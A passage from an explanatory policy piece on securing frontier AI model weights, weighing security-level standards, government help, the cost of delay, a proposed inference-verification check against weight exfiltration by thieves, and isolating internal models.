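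Legal requirements and government help depend on each other to some extent. Requiring SL4 or SL5 of companies that cannot reach those levels alone would be unfair, and perhaps pointless. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore suggests first requiring companies to tell the government what protections they have, then making the rules stricter as models improve. Companies could ask the intelligence agencies for help with the highest levels. A laboratory that accepts such help lets a government into its systems, which may worry its foreign customers.

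The main objection to strict standards is the delay they would cause, and World Journal reports that Rosen herself accepts this would have a real economic cost. A compulsory standard would at least delay every American laboratory at once, so none would lose ground to another by being careful. It would not bind laboratories in China, and opponents can argue that a slower American industry would lose its lead even without theft. The strength of that argument depends on how likely theft is, because if a laboratory gains six months by working faster and its weights are then stolen, its competitor benefits from that work too.

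Some improvements would disrupt research less than isolation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's answers for hidden data, because a thief who controls a server could smuggle the weights out in them. The checks are meant to make secret copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which would help a company move from SL3 towards SL4. Researchers could work as before, though the laboratory would have to use some computing power for the checks.

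Isolation may also become easier for the models that need it most, because a model kept for a laboratory's own research does not have to be available to the public. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* expects a growing share of the best models' value to come from this internal work. Isolation would still slow the laboratory's researchers, especially if their AI agents could no longer download software or look things up online.
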